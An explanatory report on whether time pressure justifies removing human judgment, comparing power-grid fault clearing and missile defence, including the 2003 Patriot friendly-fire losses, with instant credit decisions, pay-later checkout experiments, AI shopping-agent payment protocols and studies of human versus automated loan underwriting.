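# Commercial deadlines and human judgment: instant loans, same-day claims and real-time checkout

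## Power-line faults and missile interception: deadlines set by physics

Companies and armed forces often leave a decision to a machine because they have too little time for a person to make it. Sometimes a natural process sets the time limit, and harm follows when the time runs out, whatever anyone has agreed or promised. This is a physical deadline. A commercial deadline comes from a firm's promise, its customers' expectations or its rivals' speed. People could change it, so it is less clear that it justifies taking them out of the decision.

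A short circuit on a high-voltage power line gives the clearest example of a physical deadline, because engineers can calculate the time limit from a few properties of the generator and the network, without considering contracts or competitors.

### How a generator loses step

A large power station turns a heavy rotor in step with the grid's alternating current, which runs at 60 cycles a second in North America. The turbine pushes the rotor forward, and the grid holds it back by drawing electrical power from it. While the two balance, the rotor keeps a steady speed and sits at a fixed angle ahead of the grid, called the rotor angle, δ. The generator delivers a power of Pmax sin δ, where Pmax is the most that its connection can carry. Power therefore rises with the angle up to 90° and falls beyond it.

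Lightning or a falling tree can cause a short circuit, which engineers call a fault. A severe fault next to the station pulls the voltage close to zero, and the generator can then deliver almost no power at any angle. Steam still drives the turbine, whose valves respond too slowly to help much. The turbine's power instead speeds up the rotor, and δ grows.

When circuit breakers disconnect the faulty line, or "clear" the fault, the voltage returns. Because the angle is now larger, the generator delivers more power than the turbine puts in, and the rotor slows. If the rotor still swings past 180° − δ0, where δ0 is the angle before the fault, the generator again delivers less power than the turbine puts in. The rotor then speeds up and the generator loses step with the grid. Heavy currents flow through the generator, and protective equipment has to disconnect it, which leaves the other stations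 to make up its output.

Engineers find the point of no return with the equal-area criterion. On a graph of power against rotor angle, one area represents the energy that the rotor gains during the fault, and a second area represents the energy that the grid can take back afterwards. The generator stays in step if the second area is at least as large as the first. The critical clearing angle, δc, is the angle at which the breakers must have opened for the two to be exactly equal. For a fault that blocks all power transfer, on a network that returns to full strength once the fault is gone, the condition reduces to

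cos δc = (P / Pmax)(π − 2δ0) − cos δ0

where P is the power from the turbine and the angles are in radians.

It remains to turn the angle into a time. With no electrical pull on it, the rotor accelerates at a constant rate of ωP/(2H), so that its angle grows with the square of the time since the fault began: δ = δ0 + ωPt²/(4H). Putting δc in place of δ gives the critical clearing time:

t = √(4H(δc − δ0) / (ωP))

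Here t is in seconds. The inertia constant H is the energy stored in the spinning rotor divided by the generator's rated power, and is also in seconds. ω is the grid frequency in radians per second, which is 2π × 60 ≈ 377 for a 60 Hz system. P and Pmax are fractions or multiples of the generator's rated power.

Take a generator with H = 5 s that runs at 80% of its rating (P = 0.8) over a connection that can carry twice its rating (Pmax = 2.0). Before the fault, sin δ0 = 0.8/2.0, so δ0 is about 23.6°. The equal-area condition gives a δc of about 89.4°. The difference is 65.8°, or 1.148 radians, and the formula yields

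t = √(4 × 5 × 1.148 / (377 × 0.8)) ≈ 0.28 s

By then the rotor is turning only about 2% too fast. That small excess is all it takes.

### Relays, breakers and reaction time

A person who expects a light to come on needs roughly a quarter of a second to press a button when it does. High-voltage breakers typically need another two to five cycles of the current to interrupt it, which at 60 Hz is 33 to 83 milliseconds. Even with the fastest of these breakers, an operator who reacted that quickly, with a finger already on the button, would miss the deadline in the example by a few milliseconds, without spending any time working out which line had failed. Operators in real control rooms are far slower because they have to notice an alarm, read it and find the right control.

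Protective relays, which measure current and voltage and signal breakers to open, can recognise a severe fault in about one cycle. Britain's Grid Code, the technical rulebook for the national transmission network, specifies clearance within 80 milliseconds on 400 kV connections, measured from the start of the fault until the arc in the breaker dies. In the example, a fault of 80 milliseconds would let the rotor advance by about 5.5° out of the 65.8° available. The wide margin is there so that, if one breaker sticks, a backup scheme can still open the breakers around it before the generator loses step.

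So human review is impossible here, however many staff are available. But protection engineers decide beforehand which readings count as a fault, which breakers open and how long the backup waits, and they test these settings against simulations of the network. The relay then only opens particular breakers, and an operator who finds that it acted wrongly can usually close them again.

A relay with a bad setting will disconnect a healthy line as quickly as a faulty one, and on a heavily loaded network, losing a healthy line can cause further problems. The formula shows that people have to delegate the action to a machine, but whether a particular machine deserves that trust depends on its testing, maintenance and record of mistakes.

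The deadline is also less fixed than the word "physical" might suggest. The same equations give different limits when people change the machine, the load or the network:

| Case | δ0 | δc | Critical clearing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above (H = 5 s, P = 0.8, Pmax = 2.0) | 23.6° | 89.4° | 0.28 s |
| Twice the inertia (H = 10 s) | 23.6° | 89.4° | 0.39 s |
| Output cut to half of the rating (P = 0.5) | 14.5° | 108.0° | 0.42 s |
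| The lost line stays out, and Pmax after the fault is only 1.5 | 23.6° | 71.9° | 0.24 s |

Heavier rotating machinery lengthens the deadline, but only slowly, because t grows with the square root of H. To reach one second through inertia alone, the generator in the example would need an H of about 66 s, many times what ordinary machines have. Running the station at lower output also lengthens the deadline, but the station then sells less electricity. As the last row shows, the formula can make the network look more stable than it is, because it assumes that everything comes back after the fault. The calculation also leaves out voltage controls, damping and the other generators, which grid operators include in their simulations. No row in the table gives a person time to judge the case, and the tenth of a second or so that engineering can add is useful only to the breakers.

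### The interception window

Missile defenders have seconds to act rather than fractions of a second, which makes the argument for automation harder to settle. The time available is the distance at which they detect the missile divided by the speed at which it approaches. A missile detected at 20 km arrives in 67 seconds at 300 m/s, a little under the speed of sound, and in 20 seconds at 1,000 m/s.

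The defenders can't use all of that time to decide. Suppose they want to hit the missile at least 5 km out, and their interceptor takes 5 seconds to fly that far. The faster missile reaches the 5 km mark 15 seconds after detection, so they have to launch within 10 seconds. With the slower missile, they have 45 seconds to launch. These are round figures for illustration, but the interceptor's flight time has to be subtracted in any such system, and the radar needs part of the remaining time to establish a track and classify it.

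A person can press a button in ten seconds, but human review requires someone with the information, time and authority to change the outcome. Whether ten seconds is enough for that depends on what the operator can learn in that time and how many missiles arrive at once. If one operator has to judge ten missiles that arrive together, the operator has one second for each. Militaries call this a saturation attack, and it is the strongest case for letting the machine fire, because an attacker can always send more missiles than a crew can consider.

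Detection range matters more here than inertia does on the grid. Doubling it to 40 km in the example doubles the total window for the faster missile from 20 to 40 seconds, but triples the time before launch from 10 to 30 seconds, because the interceptor's flight and the 5 km margin take as long as before. An aircraft or a distant radar that can see past the horizon can therefore give a person enough time to check a launch decision rather than merely consent to it.

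### What Directive 3000.09 allows

The United States has written this kind of deadline into its weapons policy, in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. This version dates from January 25, 2023 and replaced one from November 2012. It may itself have been replaced, or may be soon. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. The 90 days ran out by the end of September. In July 2026, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending. The provisions below are from the 2023 text.

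The directive counts a weapon system as autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets without further input from an operator. Two under secretaries of defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve such a system before it enters formal development. A similar panel, with one under secretary replaced by another, must approve it again before the forces may field it.

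Defence against sudden attack is one of the exceptions. A system is exempt from this senior review if an operator supervises it, it selects and engages materiel targets (objects, not people), and it provides local defence against "attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". It must also protect an installation with personnel, or a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people on board. The attack must already be under way, so the missile's flight time sets the deadline.

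The exception removes a layer of approval in Washington. The rest of the directive still applies to these weapons, including the central rule that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Developers still have to test the hardware and software against an adversary who adapts. The system has to complete its engagements within the time and area the commander intended, and if it cannot, it must break off or go back to the operator. The controls have to show a trained operator which actions are the operator's and which are the machine's. An official also has to document, before development and again before fielding, that the system falls within the exception.

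Much depends on the phrase about human judgment, which the directive does not define. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the 2023 text for repeating the 2012 formula without making clear what an appropriate level would be. The American government has defended the vagueness. According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the right level changes with the environment in which a weapon operates, and the time available to engage is one of the factors. That is reasonable to a point, since no single number of seconds would suit every weapon. But it means that a shorter window lowers the amount of human judgment that counts as appropriate, and the directive sets no minimum.

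### The Patriot losses of 2003

Supervised defence against fast attack had already gone wrong before the Pentagon wrote the first version of the directive. The Patriot is a US Army system of radar, control station and launchers that shoots down aircraft and missiles. A report from CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, gives a first-hand history of its automation by a psychologist who first worked on it in the late 1970s. He counts it among the first American tactical systems that could apply lethal force with little direct oversight. Crews can run it in semi-automatic mode, where an operator has to order the launch, or in automatic mode, where the system fires unless an operator stops it.

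During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied fighters and killed three airmen, Fox News reported from the summary of a later inquiry. In a third incident, a Patriot mistakenly tracked an American fighter, whose pilot bombed the radar. According to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, 18% of Patriot engagements hit friendly aircraft, which is consistent with eleven engagements involving two aircraft and nine Iraqi missiles. A rate based on eleven events is rough, but the general in charge of Army air defence training thought it bad enough to commission a separate study of human performance.

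The British loss is the better documented of the two. Late on March 22, 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem Air Base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery shot it down, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, a summary of the RAF inquiry, records that the battery's crew mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar emissions. They had reason to hurry because such a missile would have been aimed at them. According to the ministry, they had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The inquiry also judged that if they had held their fire, the Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

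The crew had a minute to accept or reject the machine's classification, but that deadline was physical only if the classification was correct. There was no missile, so the wrong classification had created both the apparent threat and the urgency, which left the crew little time to discover the error.

The official accounts agree on most of the facts but emphasise different causes. Ivor Caplin, a junior British defence minister, told Parliament that the immediate cause was the battery's misidentification of the Tornado while following its self-defence rules of engagement (Caplin, 2004). He said contributory factors included the failure of the aircraft's "identification friend or foe" (IFF) transponder, which answers a radio challenge. FlightGlobal's report on the inquiry also listed the Patriot's criteria for classifying targets, the firing doctrine and the crew's training. US Central Command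 attributed the misidentification to the transponder. Its investigators concluded that the crew had fired in accordance with existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a release from DVIDS, the American military's media service.

If the crew followed the procedures and killed two allies, the decisions that mattered most came before the night of the accident. People had already set classification criteria broad enough for a returning jet to meet, written the self-defence rules and designed the training. Delegating a fast action to a machine, or to a crew with a minute to decide, moves human judgment to an earlier stage, where people have time for it but must decide about cases they have not seen.

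According to Central Command, the crew fired on the Tornado. FlightGlobal says the battery was in "autonomous mode", but this means that it was working without its own links to the wider network, not that it fired without human involvement. The crew had the authority to refuse and a little time to do so. But the transponder had not answered and they had a poor picture of the airspace around them, so they had almost no independent information to check the label on the screen against. A rule that a person must approve each launch would have changed little, since people did take part in this one.

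The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, examined Patriot's automatic operation across the whole campaign. The summary of its report, published that January, rated the system a "substantial success" against Iraqi missiles, with eight shot down and possibly a ninth. According to MIT Technology Review, the Board described the operating protocol as "largely automatic", with operators "trained to trust the system's software", and added that heavy missile attacks would call for such a design. SpaceNews summarised the criticism more bluntly, saying that the systems had too much autonomy and that the troops should have had a larger part in choosing targets.

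A largely automatic protocol suits an attack by many missiles at once. In 2003, however, 62 American and allied batteries engaged about nine missiles over several weeks, while coalition aircraft flew tens of thousands of sorties through the area the batteries were watching. With so many flights, even a very rare classification error had many chances to occur, and most of the objects that could be misclassified were friendly. The Army had prepared its crews for a saturation attack, so a deadline that is real in that worst case also shaped how they handled ordinary cases.

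The Board blamed poor combat identification systems and, as SpaceNews reports, an inability to combine data from the Patriot's radar with data from other sensors on the battlefield. Spending on better links would have given crews more time, because they would have known earlier whose aircraft they were looking at. That would have been as useful as a longer detection range. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the Board as finding the weakness "not exactly a surprise" and as puzzled that it had never attracted enough support for a robust fix. The pressure on the crews therefore came partly from the speed of missiles and partly from years of neglecting a known problem.

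### From interception to target selection

The argument from speed has since spread beyond interception. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on targeting, which covers how American forces decide what to attack. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes a new chapter in which the Pentagon says that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". In the same chapter, the Pentagon acknowledges that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

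An incoming missile covers its 20 km in 20 seconds whatever the two governments have agreed, but the pace at which armies choose targets depends largely on how fast each side thinks the other will go. Governments could in principle slow that pace by agreement, but they have made little progress. Just Security notes that the United Nations had hoped for a binding treaty on fully autonomous weapons by 2026, and that states still disagree about what the term means. A commander can feel this deadline as hard as a physical one, but it comes from competition with a rival, and the physics of interception does not justify it.

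## Instant credit: how a loan is approved in seconds

Lenders at an online checkout give themselves far less time than the Patriot crew had, although no physical process forces them to decide so quickly. Suppose a shopper buying a €300 armchair chooses to pay next month. The shop, or a finance company working with it, has to decide whether to lend to someone it may never have dealt with, and it wants to answer while she is still on the page.

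### From click to payout

Most of the work is fetching information. The times below are rough illustrations for a lender with good data connections, not measurements from any one firm.

| Step | What the lender uses | By computer | By a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Name, address, phone, identity document or state record | A few seconds | Minutes, or a day if the applicant has to send a new document |
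| Credit-bureau or bank data | Past debts, recent transactions | A few seconds | No faster, since an employee would send the same request |
| Score | All of the above | Milliseconds | Nobody does this by hand |
| Affordability rule | Income, spending, existing repayments | Milliseconds | 10 to 30 minutes |
| Fraud check | Device, address, other recent applications | Under a second | Minutes, or hours if someone has to phone the applicant |
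| Price | Score, cost of funds, the shop's margin | Milliseconds | Minutes |
| Approval, refusal or referral to an employee | The results of every check | Milliseconds | Minutes, plus the time the case spends in a queue |

Human review would slow the identity, affordability and fraud checks most, and these are also the checks where a person might learn something. An employee can ask why the name on a bank account differs from the name on the application. She can see that a large payment in March was a one-off car repair, or that a freelancer's income varies from month to month.

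The score is an estimate of p, the probability that the borrower will default, or fail to repay. A common method is logistic regression:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here z is a weighted sum of facts about the applicant, with weights the lender has fitted to its past loans. An applicant with z = −3 has a default probability of about 5%, and one with z = −1 about 27%. The facts can be unrelated to past debts. *The Economics of “Buy Now, Pay Later”* (Berg, Burg and colleagues, 2024) describes a German furniture shop that ran its own pay-later scheme and scored customers in real time. The shop relied mainly on data from their visit to its website, such as the device they used and the value of their basket.

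To get from a score to a decision, the lender compares what it stands to gain and lose. If it earns G on a loan that the borrower repays and loses L on a default, lending is profitable when (1 − p)G > pL, or

p < G / (G + L)

With a gain of €40 and a loss of €250, the cut-off is a default probability of 13.8%. A shop that lends its own money counts the margin on the goods as part of G, so its cut-off depends on what the customer is buying as well as on who she is. Berg and colleagues found that the furniture shop approved customers more often when the goods in their baskets had higher margins. The affordability rule is instead meant to check that the repayments would leave the borrower enough to live on, and a loan that is profitable on average can fail it.

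After an approval, the pay-later lender pays the shop, which sends the chair. A cash loan can also arrive almost at once. In *Latest solution to support the Bank’s personal financing business growth expectations* (2022), Maybank promised Malaysian customers up to RM100,000 within 10 seconds of approval and without income documents. The offer was for people with a salaried account at the bank, so the bank could see their income before they applied. A lender can also approve a loan at once and pay it out later, and a Mexican study has linked this delay to fewer defaults.

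### What lenders claim about their speed

The best-known promise of this kind comes from MYbank (2022), a Chinese online bank that lends to small businesses. It advertises a "310" model, with three minutes to apply, one second to approve and zero human interaction. These are the company's own figures, from a press release of April 2022, and they separate the time taken to collect information from the time taken to decide. If an employee spent ten minutes on a case, the decision would take 600 times as long, but the applicant's total wait would increase from three minutes to about thirteen, as long as there was no queue.

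Companies elsewhere describe the same split. FICO, which sells credit-scoring software, claims that the Singaporean bank GXS makes credit decisions in milliseconds, while most approved applicants need up to three minutes to complete the process. OCBC, another Singaporean bank, attributed its instant approvals to a national data service that fills in an applicant's address and proof of income. In 2018 UOB, also in Singapore, cut the average approval time for a car loan from three working days to 15 minutes, according to its *Harnessing Technology to Make Banking Simpler, Smarter and Safer*. It did this by removing manual forms and paper documents and connecting its credit engine to government and credit-bureau data. Paperwork probably caused much of the old delay, and a lender can eliminate paperwork and still have a person judge the application.

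Upstart, an American company that runs an online lending marketplace, reports in its quarterly filing, *Form 10-Q/A* (2026), that 91% of its loans in the second quarter of 2026 were fully automated, down from 92% a year earlier. It uses AI models to check identity and income, detect fraud and catch "loan stacking", where someone borrows from several lenders before any of them can see the other debts.

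The 91% is a share of loans made, so it leaves out applicants who did not get one. In the same quarter, 19.7% of the rate inquiries that Upstart considered legitimate led to a loan. Of every 1,000 such inquiries, 197 became loans, about 179 of them without any human involvement by the company. The other 803 ended in a refusal, an offer that the borrower turned down or an unfinished application. For car and home loans, Upstart also measures automation only up to approval, because local rules and outside parties often require human action before the money is transferred.

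Even so, 9% of the roughly 558,000 loans Upstart made in those three months is about 50,000. A company that advertises instant approval can evidently also handle many loans through a slower process that involves staff.

Affirm, one of the largest American pay-later firms, has long told investors that it makes a separate credit decision for each purchase, in real time. Deciding this way lets a lender react when a customer's finances get worse, but it also imposes a deadline at every checkout. A lender that set a spending limit in advance could take longer to assess the customer and leave only the fraud check for the moment of purchase.

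Lenders also automate loans that aren't urgent. In Upstart's *UPST Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), managers reported that more than a quarter of the company's home loans were fully automated, and that borrowers took six days on average to get from application to signing. Buying a house takes weeks, yet Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, economists at Rice University and the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, report that lenders put around two thirds of the US mortgages issued in 2023 through one of two automated underwriting systems. Cost explains this better than speed does, and Upstart lists the automated share as a driver of its margins and operating efficiency. Lenders that say they have no time for human review may also want to avoid the expense.

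People still need to monitor the results of automated lending. Upstart forecasts that its personal loans from five quarters between 2023 and 2024 will earn less than their target returns. An employee reviewing one application at a time would probably not have predicted this, because a shift in the economy or a flaw in the model only becomes visible across thousands of loans. Someone has to check the model itself, and can do so without a checkout deadline.

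### The abandoned basket

The deadline at the checkout comes from the merchant. A shop has often paid for the advertising that brought the customer to its site, and that money is wasted if she leaves while waiting for a credit decision. She can also easily switch to a competitor's site. Merchants therefore want lenders who answer at once, and lenders compete for their business.

In February and March 2022, the furniture shop ran a randomised test to measure how offering credit affected its sales. It showed the pay-later option to 74,128 customers and hid it from 948, leaving prices and the other ways to pay unchanged. Without the option, about 71% of the customers who reached the checkout bought something within a week. With it, that share rose by 9 percentage points. Revenue per customer was €222 without the option and rose by between €41 and €47, or about 20%, with it. Berg and colleagues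 found no comparable effect in a similar test in which the shop varied the availability of PayPal, so the gain did not come simply from offering another way to pay. The *Journal of Financial Economics* published the study in September 2025.

The experiment tested the effect of offering credit, not the effect of speed, because every customer who chose to pay later got an answer in real time. But the result does suggest a rough limit on what the shop would lose by making all its customers wait. If a slow offer is worth at least as much to the shop as no offer, the loss would be no more than the 9 points of purchases and 20% of revenue that the offer had brought in. It could be much smaller, because some people would wait. It could also exceed that limit if the wait annoyed customers who would otherwise have paid by card.

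The ceiling varies with credit score. The offer raised purchases by more than 13 points among customers near the bottom of the credit-score range and by less than 5 points among those near the top. So the customers a lender would most want a person to review are also those whose purchases depend most on getting credit. This makes sales to them more valuable to the shop, but it may also make them more willing to wait, since fewer of them switch to another way of paying.

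Other details of the study suggest that the deadline was less strict than it appeared. The shop refused about 13% of the customers who chose to pay later and returned them to the checkout, with their baskets intact, to pay another way. The researchers counted purchases over a whole week because customers quite often left the site and came back. The average shipping time was almost 26 days. For a typical order, the shop could have accepted the sale provisionally, spent a day reviewing a doubtful credit application and still delivered on time or a day late.

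German law also delayed the credit check. Berg and colleagues note that the shop may not run one until the customer has chosen to pay later, and it listed the payment options only at the checkout. If it had offered the choice when the customer first put a chair in her basket, the lender would have had the rest of the shopping trip to consider her application.

Customers' expectations are harder to determine. Aidala, Koşar and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Consumer Demand for “Buy Now, Pay Later”*, asked Americans to choose between hypothetical payment plans and estimated that the average person's willingness to pay for the standard pay-later package was negative. Younger, poorer and less creditworthy people differed from that average. Like the German experiment, the study covers the whole package, so it can't show how much of the demand is for speed.

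### When software does the shopping

In 2025 and 2026, technology companies began letting people shop and pay through AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user. The buyer may be asleep when the purchase goes through, so payment protocols have to establish beforehand what she has agreed to.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, uses digitally signed records called mandates. A buyer who is present signs a cart mandate, which fixes the items and the price. If she wants the agent to buy something later without her, she signs an intent mandate in advance. It describes what she wants and sets conditions, such as a price limit, a list of acceptable merchants and an expiry date. She also decides whether the agent must check with her before completing the purchase. The bank and the card network receive a third record, which shows that an agent took part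 and whether the buyer was present.

OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published their Agentic Commerce Protocol in the same month. Under the protocol, the buyer confirms the order, and the merchant then receives a payment token that works only for that merchant, up to a set amount and for a limited time.

In both designs the buyer decides in advance, and she approves a payment. Her signature under a €300 limit doesn't show that she could repay a €300 loan. If the agent picked a pay-later option, the debt may exist before the borrower or anyone at the lender has thought about it. A careful buyer would want to settle beforehand whether the agent may borrow at all.

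Software agents also weaken the usual argument for speed, which is that customers abandon slow applications. An agent can wait a day for a referral as easily as a second. Speed can still matter, since the price may change or the chair may sell out. An agent told to finish quickly might also choose whichever lender answers first, and lenders would then compete on speed for programs that don't need a quick answer.

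### Whether people improve lending decisions

More time for human review is worthwhile only if reviewers use it well. Earlier findings on automated underwriting are mostly favourable. Khoei, an economist at the University of Kentucky, summarises them as showing that it speeds up applications without making defaults worse, reduces discrimination and extends credit to more people.

The largest direct comparison comes from car loans. One of the ten biggest American car lenders introduced an automated system in 2013 alongside its human underwriters and assigned each application at random to one or the other. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *Rise of the Machines*, analysed about two million applications from 4,000 dealerships, which led to some 140,000 loans. The automated loans earned 10.2% more profit (up 2.7 percentage points from 26.4%) and had a 6.8% lower default rate (down 1.6 points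 from just under 24%). The automated system also charged about 0.44 points more interest, so borrowers probably paid for part of the lender's gain.

The machine was simple. According to Jansen and colleagues, it was an equation that the lender had derived from a regression on risk factors, while the underwriters followed guidelines that sorted borrowers into tiers with one interest rate for each tier. The underwriters had a reason to exploit the cutoffs between tiers. Indarte (2021), in a discussion of *Rise of the Machines*, pointed out that they earned about $41 per contract on average, plus a quarterly payment that depended on how their loans performed. A loan worth more than 125% of the car's value required an exception and a higher rate. Just below that cutoff, underwriters took on riskier borrowers at lower rates, and after three years the automated loans there had a default rate 8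 percentage points lower than the underwriters' loans. A firm could fix some of this by changing how it pays its staff.

However, incentives may not explain everything. The abstract of *Rise of the Machines* reports that people and the machine did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but people did worse on risky and complex ones. This weakens the case for sending difficult applications to a person. The researchers measured complexity by how hard it was to predict a default from the file, and an underwriter with only the same file has no obvious advantage. Indarte asked whether the result would hold for small-business loans, where lenders rely more on information that never reaches a database. She also wanted more evidence on how the lender had randomised the applications. The experiment compared decisions by people and the machine, but did not vary how long they had to decide.

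Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, tested what happens when people can adjust a machine's credit recommendations. They studied 428 suppliers that sell to other businesses on credit. Each month, a scoring platform used a neural network to recommend how much credit each customer should get. The researchers gave a random half of the suppliers a slider to raise or lower the recommended amount based on their "expertise and private information". These suppliers increased their departures from the recommendations by 18% more than the other half did.

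Customers of the suppliers with sliders later paid better and had better credit scores. But the improvement in credit risk came entirely from very opaque private firms, with neither public accounts nor a social media presence. For every other group, human discretion made no difference or did harm. Where suppliers competed hard for the same customers, those with sliders took on worse risks and won more orders. Competition can evidently distort people's judgment even when they have plenty of time.

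Costello and colleagues warn that the experiment was short and that trade credit may not resemble other lending. One of them also sat on the platform's advisory board. Still, unlike a lender at a checkout, these suppliers made their decisions monthly and had often dealt with the customer before.

Newer research is consistent with this. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China. According to May 2026 slides for the paper, the lender relied on loan officers alone from 2016 to 2020 and on AI alone from 2021 to mid-2023, then brought loan officers back to decide with the help of AI recommendations. Chen, Cheng and colleagues found that in this last phase, the officers added more profit when the decision drew on "soft" information, which is hard to put into numbers, and less when their interests differed from the lender's.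 The study compares loans within one firm, so it is weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

How lenders ask people to use a recommendation also matters. In a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University, loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when they were encouraged to question the AI's advice, according to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). The Patriot crews had learned not to question their system. Together, these studies support human review when the reviewer can find out something the system doesn't know, has no financial reason to approve the case and feels free to disagree. They don't support having an employee spend a few seconds looking at information the system already has.

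### Referring 150 applications out of 1,000

In an example with invented numbers, a lender receives 1,000 applications. Of these, 850 are clear, and the system approves 800 and refuses 50, as any reviewer would. The other 150 are doubtful. If the lender approved them all, 120 would repay and 30 would default, but it can't tell which are which. As before, the lender earns €40 on each repaid loan and loses €250 on each default.

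If the system decides everything at once, it has to split the 150 applicants by score. If it approves the 90 with the best scores and 9 of them default, the lender makes 81 × €40 − 9 × €250 = €990 and turns away 39 people who would have repaid.

Suppose instead that the lender refers the 150 applicants to human reviewers, which takes a day. One in five gives up, which removes 24 good borrowers and 6 bad ones. Reviewers spend ten minutes on each of the remaining 120, at €8 a case. They phone the applicant or ask for a bank statement, and approve 84 of the 96 good borrowers and 4 of the 24 bad ones. The lender makes 84 × €40 − 4 × €250 − 120 × €8 = €1,400.

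| What the lender does with the 150 | Repaid loans | Defaults | Cost of review | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decides at once by score | 81 | 9 | €0 | €990 |
| Refers them, and reviewers learn something new | 84 | 4 | €960 | €1,400 |
| Refers them, and reviewers only repeat the score | about 65 | about 7 | €960 | about −€170 |

With these numbers, referral raises profit only if the reviewers learn something and enough applicants stay. With useful reviewers, the profit is €1,750 times the share of applicants who stay, so instant decisions are more profitable when more than about 43% leave. That threshold would be lower if good borrowers left more readily than bad ones, which they might, because they are more likely to have other offers.

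The gains for applicants are mixed. Five fewer end up with a debt they can't repay. But 36 good borrowers still go without the loan, down only slightly from 39. Of these, 24 would not wait and 12 were wrongly refused by the reviewers. Some laws let refused applicants have a person look at their case afterwards, but only if they ask.

Making all 1,000 applicants wait would cost the lender much more. If 16 of the 800 clear approvals default, the 800 loans together earn €27,360, and losing a fifth of them would cost €5,472. That is about thirteen times the €410 the lender gained by referring the doubtful cases, and reviewers would have nothing to find in the clear ones. A merchant has good reason to resist delaying everyone, but that reason doesn't apply to delaying 150 people. The lender could still answer 85% of its applicants in seconds and spend about 20 hours of staff time on the rest.

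Whether to make doubtful applicants wait depends on what share of them would leave, which a lender can measure. The furniture shop measured the value of its pay-later option by hiding it from a few hundred customers. It could just as easily have asked a few hundred doubtful applicants to wait until the next day and counted how many left.

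## A slower payout: the Mexican digital loan study

In *Too Fast, Too Furious?*, Burlando, Kuhn and Prina (2023) used an online lender's records in Mexico to measure how waiting for a loan affected repayment. The lender kept thousands of approved borrowers waiting for their money for reasons unrelated to the borrowers themselves. The study found that those who waited about twenty hours instead of ten were 21% less likely to default. The *Journal of Development Economics* published the study in 2025, but the estimates below are from the 2023 working paper.

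### The lender and its payout queue

The loans ranged from 1,500 to 3,000 pesos, about $75 to $150, and ran for 7 to 30 days. Interest, taxes and fees came to as much as 478.8% a year, and repaying early saved the borrower nothing. The lender promised money in "minutes" on its website. Applicants sent a photo of their identity card and one of themselves, gave their bank details, and learned in the same browsing session whether the lender had approved them.

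The payout took longer. An employee phoned first-time borrowers, but not returning ones, to verify their identity. Each loan then joined a queue in a spreadsheet. About two to four times a day, an employee sent the whole queue to the lender's bank, which paid everyone in it at once. The lender kept no timetable, and borrowers didn't know that it paid in batches. Someone whose loan reached the spreadsheet a minute too late had to wait for the next batch, often until the next morning.

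The researchers studied 11,512 loans to 7,206 people, paid out between November 2018 and May 2019. Borrowers defaulted on 26.7% of them. The rate was 32% for first loans and 22% for repeat loans, which the lender offered only to people who had repaid before.

### Comparing borrowers on either side of a cutoff

In the raw records, the repayment rate was about 0.1 percentage points lower for each extra hour borrowers waited. But some waited longer because they had made a mistake on the form or had not answered the phone, and they may be less likely to repay anyway. A simple comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of the wait from the reasons for it.

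Burlando and colleagues avoided this with a regression discontinuity, a method that compares cases just on either side of a cutoff. On December 14, 2018, for example, the lender's payouts clustered around 9 a.m., noon, 3 p.m. and 6 p.m. If a returning customer had to apply by 4 p.m. that day to get into the last batch, someone who applied at 3:50 would have the money by evening, while someone who applied at 4:30 would wait until the next morning. Neither would know about the cutoff, which moved from day to day, so there is no reason to expect one to be more reliable than the other. If repayment jumps where the wait jumps, the wait is the likely cause.

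In simplified form, the researchers fitted the equation

R = a + bD + cA + d(D × A) + controls

R is 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 otherwise. D is the time of the application measured from the cutoff, and A is 1 for applications after the cutoff and 0 for those before. The terms with b and d let repayment change gradually with the time of application, at different rates before and after the cutoff. The coefficient c is the jump in repayment at the cutoff, which is the effect of missing the batch.

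The lender had not recorded any cutoffs, so the researchers reconstructed them. Payments in the same batch reached borrowers within seconds of each other, so they used a clustering algorithm to sort the loans into batches. They then treated the last application in each batch as the cutoff. This introduced a bias, because an application submitted a few minutes later might also have been in time and missed the batch only because something about it was slow to check. They therefore dropped the last application in each batch and everything submitted in the following 20 minutes.

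### The size of the effect

| Loans | Default rate | Extra wait after missing a batch | Change in repayment | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 26.7% | 9.8 hours | +5.6 points | 0.018 |
| First loans | 32% | 10.9 hours | +5.4 points | 0.110 |
| Repeat loans | 22% | 8.3 hours | +7.4 points | 0.029 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the wait had no effect. The 21% reduction in defaults is the 5.6-point rise in repayment divided by the default rate of 26.7%. For every 1,000 borrowers whose loans were delayed, about 56 more repaid than would have without the wait. For most of the others, the wait made no difference to whether they repaid.

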